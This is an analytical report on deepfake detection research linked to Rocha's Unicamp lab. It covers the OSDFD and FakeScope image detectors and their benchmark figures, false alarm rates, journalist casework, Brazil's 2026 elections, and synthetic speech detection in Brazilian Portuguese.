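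| Test dataset | OSDFD AUC | OSDFD EER | Forensics Adapter AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 93.23% | 16.29% | 93.87% |
| WDF | 87.16% | 19.51% | 85.64% |
| DFDC preview | 83.13% | 25.76% | 91.40% |
| DFDC | 80.65% | 27.53% | 83.77% |
| DFR | 99.62% | 1.49% | 97.48% |
| FFIW | 97.20% | 9.76% | 85.12% |
| Average | 90.17% | 16.72% | 89.55% |

OSDFD had the best average, but Forensics Adapter did better on three of the six datasets. OSDFD's average would be 88.3% without DFR, a less demanding test since even plain Xception scored above 90% on it. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker DFDC results to large differences between DFDC and FF++ and to compression, which suppresses traces of forgery.

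Performance also varied with the type of manipulation. On three sets of fakes from DF40, a newer collection covering 40 forgery methods, the CLIP version's AUC on single frames was 90.77% for face swaps and 90.09% for entirely generated faces. For reenactment, in which a program transfers one person's expressions to another's face, the AUC was 71.06% and the EER was 35%. In a separate test on compressed FF++ videos, the ViT-B version also did relatively badly on Face2Face, which changes expressions. The team explains that the method is better suited to detecting oddities of appearance than those of expression and motion.

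OSDFD judges each frame separately, so it can't use unnatural movement as evidence. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the method to networks that process video. They also report that performance drops under the most severe image distortions they tried, and warn that unbalanced training data may make detectors less accurate for some demographic groups. Rocha is supervising a doctorate, funded by FAPESP until August 2029, on detecting deepfakes in images and videos.

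### What produced the improvement

Most of the gain came from keeping the original network's weights fixed. Kong and colleagues trained the ViT-B version on fakes from three of the four FF++ manipulation programs, tested it on fakes from the fourth, and repeated this for each program. The average AUC was 68.2% when they retrained every weight and 84.3% when they trained only the inserted modules.

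The evidence for style mixing is weaker. In the same kind of test, adding it to a network that already had both kinds of module raised the AUC from 83.2% to 83.6%. The gain appeared larger on other datasets, with the AUC on Celeb-DF rising from 80.76% to 83.35%. But when the team repeated the training with mixing from seven random starting points, the AUC on Celeb-DF averaged 79.59%, plus or minus 1.83 points. That is below the single result without mixing, so chance could account for the whole improvement on this dataset. A fair comparison would repeat the training both with and without mixing.

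Mixing achieved its main purpose, reducing the share of missed fakes from 30.7% to 22.8% on Celeb-DF, from 15.4% to 11.0% on DFR and from 23.6% to 16.1% on WDF. But it probably also made the detector flag more real faces as fake. If half the Celeb-DF test faces were fake, catching the extra fakes would have raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about an additional 3.5% of the real faces.

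More varied training data also helped. Without any mixing, training on fakes from all four manipulation programs instead of one raised the AUC on Celeb-DF from 75.85% to 80.76%.

### What the 90% figure means

Researchers use "open-set" in several ways. The one-class stage of Diniz and Rocha's system models real faces and rejects whatever doesn't fit. OSDFD is a real-or-fake classifier meant to work on a wider range of fakes, and it has no "unknown" category. *Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labels a face "unknown" if it doesn't score high enough in any known class.

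OSDFD depends on labelled fakes as well as real images, and its style mixing works only on fakes, but press coverage has blurred this. In July 2026, Rocha discussed OSDFD with Sputnik Brasil, the Brazilian service of a Russian state news outlet. The resulting article, *O fim do jogo para as deepfakes?* (Acácio, 2026), says the detector doesn't rely only on deepfakes but uses real images to learn what is normal, such as skin texture, lighting and shadow. The single-centre loss does something similar when it gathers real faces into a cluster.

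Vicentini (2026), in the *Superinteressante* magazine article *Pesquisadores da Unicamp criam modelo que detecta deepfakes inéditos*, gives a description closer to the paper, presenting the detector as combining patterns from real and manipulated images. The article isn't independent coverage, however. FAPESP lists Juliana Vicentini as the holder of a science-journalism scholarship attached to Horus, with Rocha as principal investigator.

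Acácio also reports 90% recognition on unknown databases, without naming the measure. The most likely source is the CLIP version's average AUC of 90.17%. If so, the figure means that a random fake scores above a random real video about 90% of the time, not that the detector classifies 90% of videos correctly. The average EER of 16.72% is a better guide to mistakes. With the threshold set on each dataset to make the two error rates equal, the detector would miss about one fake in six and wrongly flag about one real video in six.

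Rocha told Acácio that he hoped to halve the remaining 10% within six months to a year, or between January and July 2027. If the 10% is the gap between the current AUC and 100%, his target is an AUC of about 95%.

### How many alarms would be false

If one video in a hundred were fake, as in the newsroom example, most alarms would be false even from a detector that really did classify nine videos in ten correctly. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and applies OSDFD's average EER and error rates of 10% and 5%.

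| Error rate on both real and fake videos | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 83 | 1,655 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% would prevent 495 false alarms, but five out of six alarms would still be false. Raising the threshold would cause detectors to miss more fakes, which is already their main weakness on unfamiliar data. Alarms are much more reliable when there is reason to suspect a video before testing it. If half the videos were fake, a detector with 10% error rates would be right in 90% of its alarms.

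The balanced error rates in the table are also optimistic, because finding the right threshold requires labelled examples from the new source. Someone checking a video from an unknown generator has none, and a threshold chosen on FF++ may work poorly on that generator's videos.

Lopes and colleagues are similarly cautious in their review. They judge detectors far from reliable outside controlled conditions, since many do well in the laboratory but lose accuracy when the media's origin, resolution or manipulation technique changes. They cite OSDFD's style mixing as a promising response, but not enough to make detectors work consistently on unfamiliar fakes.

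## Explaining a verdict, and checking real videos and audio

OSDFD returns only a score, which doesn't tell a journalist what is wrong with a picture. *FakeScope* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also gives reasons in words. FakeScope is a large multimodal model, a language model connected to an image-recognition network, so a user can ask it questions about a picture. Yixuan Li of City University of Hong Kong led the work, and Rocha was one of seven authors. They posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it in 2026.

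### How the team made the training data

To train the model, the team built FakeChain, a dataset of 47,594 images, each paired with an explanation of why it is real or fake. Half of the images are real and half come from 17 generators, including StyleGAN, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Writing every explanation by hand would have taken too long, so people did only part of the work.

Thirty trained annotators judged whether images were AI-generated and picked from 16 categories of visible clues, such as texture, anatomy, reflection and perspective, to support their judgement. Two people annotated each image, and the team kept only the clues both chose. Annotators also wrote full explanations for 50 fake and 50 real images, to serve as examples.

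GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the rest. Its prompt contained the picture, the agreed clues, three to five of the human examples and the right answer, so it didn't have to work out whether the picture was fake. For a fake with the clues "texture" and "shadow", it had to explain how the texture and shadows showed that the picture was fake.

The team then used GPT-4o and another language model, Mistral, to turn the explanations into FakeInstruct, a set of about two million training questions and answers. About 47,000 ask only whether an image is real or fake. Another 95,000 ask for overall reasoning, 715,000 concern particular clues, and 1.19 million are broader discussions. Some of the discussions suggest how to make a generated picture more realistic, which could also help forgers.

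Li and colleagues trained two versions of FakeScope on this material, starting from the models mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-v1.5. They froze the image-recognition network and adjusted only the language model and the connection between the two.

### Reading a probability from a word

A language model gives every possible next word a score and, in the simplest setting, outputs the word with the highest one. To get a number from FakeScope, the team has it complete the sentence "This image is …" and compares the scores of two words:

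probability of fake = e^*F* / (e^*F* + e^*R*)

*F* is the score for "fake" and *R* is the score for "real". Each includes variants such as capitalised forms. If *F* is 3 and *R* is 1, the probability of "fake" is 0.88. If *F* is 1.2 and *R* is 1, the model still outputs "fake", but the probability is only 0.55.

Asking the model to state a probability worked much worse than using the word scores. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by average precision, which, like AUC, is higher when a detector ranks more fakes above real images. On WildRF, a balanced set of social media images where guessing would score about 50%, the mPLUG-Owl2 version scored 90% with the word scores and 52% with stated probabilities. The word-score result fell to 81% when the words compared were "artificial" and "genuine".

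These scores are useful for ranking images by how suspicious they look, but a high average precision doesn't make them probabilities. Among images that score 0.88, for example, the share that are fake may not be 88%.

### How well FakeScope detects fakes

The paper's highest accuracy is 99.68%, on FakeBench, a test set that Li, Rocha and others had built earlier. GPT-4V scored 78.03% and the best human 87.5%. But the training data covered all ten generators in FakeBench, or versions of them, so this was close to a closed-set test.

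Li and colleagues also tested their detector on images from 11 generators and editing methods absent from training. Average precision was 95.67% for the mPLUG-Owl2 version and 94.68% for the LLaVA version. The best rival, the general multimodal model Qwen-VL, reached 73.52%. CNNSpot, a conventional detector from 2020 that the team retrained on the same images, reached 60.71%.

The results on one of these sets, which contains face deepfakes, are odd. The mPLUG-Owl2 version scored 99.96% and the LLaVA version only 73.64%, although both had the same training data. InstructBLIP, a general model with no forensic training, scored 97.48%, so a high score on this set is weak evidence that a model has learned forensics.

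The tests on images from social media are closer to how a fact-checker would use the model. The table gives AUCs for three collections of images from particular platforms and three sets of images made by particular generators and posted on X.

| Test images | FakeScope (mPLUG-Owl2) | FakeScope (LLaVA) | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 91.45% | 78.60% | 82.94% |
| Facebook | 85.43% | 73.23% | 79.27% |
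| X | 92.14% | 76.09% | 86.46% |
| DALL-E 3 | 89.43% | 87.44% | 91.85% |
| Firefly | 88.56% | 81.76% | 83.39% |
| Midjourney | 84.04% | 83.40% | 87.26% |
| Average | 88.51% | 80.09% | 85.20% |

The better version of FakeScope scored about three points higher than CNNSpot on average, and the other version scored five points lower. CNNSpot was also at a disadvantage because the team retrained it without altered copies of the training images, and they acknowledge that leaving these out makes such detectors markedly worse.

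The 17 generators in FakeScope's training data all date from 2024 or earlier, with FLUX.1 among the newest. Newer ones, such as FLUX.2 and the latest image generators in ChatGPT and Gemini, are therefore missing. The generators named in the tests are no more recent, so the paper gives no direct evidence of how FakeScope performs on current ones.

### How far to trust the explanations

Li and colleagues write that the reasoning in their data is a post-hoc explanation and should not be equated with the actual cause of the model's judgement. FakeScope's probability comes from the word that completes "This image is …", before the model has written any reasons. Its explanation may therefore describe a real flaw, such as a badly drawn shadow, that had no effect on the score.

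The team did ask six annotators to compare pairs of explanations for 100 images. GPT-4V had written one explanation in each pair with the team's full prompt and the other with a plain prompt. The annotators preferred the first in 99.17% of cases, which is 595 of 600 if everyone judged every image. This is good evidence that the human clues and examples improved GPT-4V's writing. However, the study tested the training material, not FakeScope's own answers, and people can prefer an explanation that is clear, detailed and wrong. If the plain prompt also left out the right answer, some of the rejected explanations probably supported the wrong verdict, which would have made the choice easy.

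A multiple-choice test better measures whether FakeScope can find particular visual clues. The mPLUG-Owl2 version gave almost perfect verdicts on FakeBench but answered only 78.5% of this test's 3,000 questions correctly. GPT-4V scored 66.6%, and guessing would score about 35%.

Training on explanations seems to have improved detection. Average precision on WildRF was 82% after training on only the real-or-fake questions and 90% after training on all of FakeInstruct. Part of that gain may come from having about 40 times as many training examples.

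Researchers could test FakeScope's explanations directly by repairing the flaw cited in its explanation and checking whether its score falls. Li and colleagues report no such test. This test will matter more if visible flaws become rarer, as Cardenuto and colleagues predicted in their 2023 review. A model trained to name visible flaws could then produce a correct verdict based on invisible traces and output a made-up visible reason for it.

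### Videos sent in by journalists

In March 2026, journalists at the news agency AFP asked Recod.ai to check a video of a supposed bomb explosion at the port of Haifa in Israel. The request came through Witness, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student supervised by Rocha, examined the video with several tools and concluded that it was probably fake, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

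Vicente's report identified frames that were very likely artificial. Besides the oddly smooth smoke, he described blurred buildings in the background, light on the smoke that did not match the position of the sun, and an explosion that blurred just as it happened. The pixel-inconsistency tool, which looks for breaks in the pattern a camera leaves, highlighted the smoke as possibly added by AI.

The word "probably" is appropriate because compression can also blur buildings and smooth out smoke. The pixel tool had also done poorly in tests on compressed photographs and at deciding whether an image was edited at all. The mismatched light is a different kind of evidence, so the case is stronger than it would be with the tool's map alone.

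Another video from Witness showed Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, apparently suggesting that he planned to criminalise Hezbollah. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that it was fake and that two tools found different signs:

| Tool | What it flagged |
|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection System, which analyses the faces of well-known people | A watch that changed model, unnatural facial movements, distortions in the background |
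| FakeScope | Distortions in a flag, problems at the edges of the image |

Rocha said the laboratory received 20 suspect videos in all of 2025 and had already analysed about 10 with Witness in the first months of 2026. The laboratory has also helped the news site G1 and the fact-checking agency Lupa. The police forces of both houses of Brazil's Congress have the deepfake detection tool for their own use, but the magazine reports no results from them.

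These cases show that journalists find the laboratory's help useful, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The cases are few, and the magazine describes only two, both judged fake or probably fake. Measuring how often the tools wrongly flag real footage would require a record of every case and a reliable way to establish the truth afterwards. Vicente calls the casework a "living laboratory" because real videos expose limitations that datasets don't.

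### The 2026 elections and a WhatsApp filter

Recod.ai was expected to formalise a partnership with Lupa for Brazil's October 2026 elections, but it is unclear whether it did. Lupa did run a monitoring project called VigIA, which found 554 deepfakes among 920 items made with AI, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Most of the posts lacked the label that electoral rules require. The count covered 16 August to 28 September, according to Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reports that by the day before the 25 October runoff, Lupa had counted 1,423 AI-made election posts, 54% of them unlabelled.

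The electoral court also worked with Google on a YouTube tool that finds AI videos imitating candidates. Nery (2026), in *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para mapear deepfakes de candidatos nas eleições*, reports a promise to find them within two days. That could be too slow for a deepfake released on the eve of the runoff. The court's president, Nunes Marques, warned in May that such a deepfake could reach millions of voters before any court ruled on it, Acácio reports.

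Rocha plans to reach the public through a filter attached to WhatsApp. A user would click on a suspicious item and receive a warning if the program classified it as likely to be fake. He told Acácio that the detection software currently runs on servers and that an early aim is to make it light enough to run on phones.

The filter now in development starts with scams, such as fake lovers, appeals for donations and requests to send money to a relative. It does not yet cover deepfakes, but some scams use them. In a 2025 video, forgers changed the speech of the footballer Paulo Henrique Ganso so that he seemed to offer free shirts. They linked to a page where they asked fans for personal data and a delivery fee. A scam filter might catch something like this from the link and the payment request, without checking whether the video was real.

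### Why checking single frames misses motion

The laboratory's tool could analyse only still images when Pesquisa FAPESP described it in April 2026, so Vicente had to check videos frame by frame. A common way to combine the results into one verdict is to take a vote across the frames or average their scores. Shuffling the frames wouldn't change the verdict, so it can't depend on how anything moves.

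In the Aoun video, for example, a later frame shows a different watch from an earlier one. Each frame can look normal on its own, so the mistake appears only when someone compares the two.

Averaging can also hide a short edit. Suppose a ten-second video has 300 frames, and a forger has altered 30 of them. If the altered frames score 0.9 and the others 0.1, the average is 0.18 and the video passes as real. Taking the highest score would catch the edit but cause more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of real frames, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one frame in 95% of real 300-frame videos. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so mistakes tend to occur together, but false alarms would still be a problem in long videos.

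In a 2023 review, Cardenuto and colleagues wrote that extending image detectors to video was in its early stages. They knew of no method designed specifically to detect wholly generated video. Researchers had already built deepfake detectors that used movement, such as by checking the lips, head position or faint changes in skin colour caused by the pulse. Cardenuto and colleagues recommended also looking for unnatural motion in generated scenes, and training detectors on videos of varied quality so that compression and blur would not cause errors.

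### Fake speech in Brazilian Portuguese

Most of Rocha's published detectors are visual, so they can't check a cloned voice in a phone message. FAPESP's *Robust feature learning and multi-modality investigations for Synthetic Realities* describes a postdoctoral project under him that FAPESP funded until September 2026. The project included combining different media to detect deepfakes.

The 2023 review covers other researchers' work on audio. Some detectors summarise a recording's frequencies as a list of numbers and classify the list. Others convert the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time, and analyse it with an image network. Cardenuto and colleagues called the shortage of large datasets of synthetic audio a critical challenge.

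Another Brazilian group has since built ParlaSpoof-BR, a dataset of political speech described in *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026). It starts from 2,000 recordings of 40 speakers in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The team made 20,000 fully synthetic versions with ten voice generators, and 16,000 more in which AI replaced only part of the speech. They then tested three existing detectors that had all done very well on the standard benchmark, ASVspoof 2019.

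| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 2019 | EER on ParlaSpoof-BR | Real recordings wrongly flagged on ParlaSpoof-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 49.62% | 90.04% |
| AASIST-L | 0.99% | 53.95% | 94.52% |
| DF-Arena-1B | 1.14% | 33.83% | 42.01% |

AASIST and AASIST-L labeled almost every recording as fake. AASIST-L's accuracy was still 90.76%, because 94.7% of the test recordings were fake. DF-Arena-1B, a much larger model trained in several languages, detected at least 99% of the fakes from eight of the ten generators, but only 61% of those from VoxCPM2 and 48% from Qwen3-TTS.

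Small edits were the hardest to detect. Gris and colleagues had a language model choose the smallest edit that would alter a speaker's meaning, such as changing "approved" to "rejected" or "15%" to "51%". The detector DF-Arena-1B flagged 9.49% of these recordings. It normally analyses only the first four seconds, so the team also ran it on overlapping four-second windows across each recording. That raised detection from 26% to 76% when AI had regenerated a quarter of the words, but only to 16% for the smallest edits.

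Taken at face value, these figures mean that the detector flagged untouched speeches more often than edited ones. Unless the tests used different thresholds, it was probably responding to something other than the edit, such as how the files had been processed. Processing had a large effect. The detector wrongly flagged 18.7% of real recordings after MP3 compression, 94.8% after OGG compression, and 98.9% after processing by a program that cleans up speech. By comparison, differences between men and women and between regions of Brazil were under three percentage points.

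A newer detector from the company Neural Defend does better on fully synthetic speech but has some of the same weaknesses. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the model reliably detects such speech, even over the telephone, but usually misses a single replaced word or short phrase. The share of fakes it catches drops by about 40 percentage points when someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it again. Its other weak spots include Portuguese audio from social media.

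Brazilian accents may provide a more specific clue. In *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026) found that speech generators tend to blend the country's regional accents into one that no real speaker has. They compared 364 real speakers with 57 synthetic voices, and a classifier that used only features of certain consonants had an average EER of 2.5%. The method builds a profile of each speaker from up to 50 recordings, and its accuracy improved only once it had more than about ten, far more than a fact-checker with a single voice message would have.
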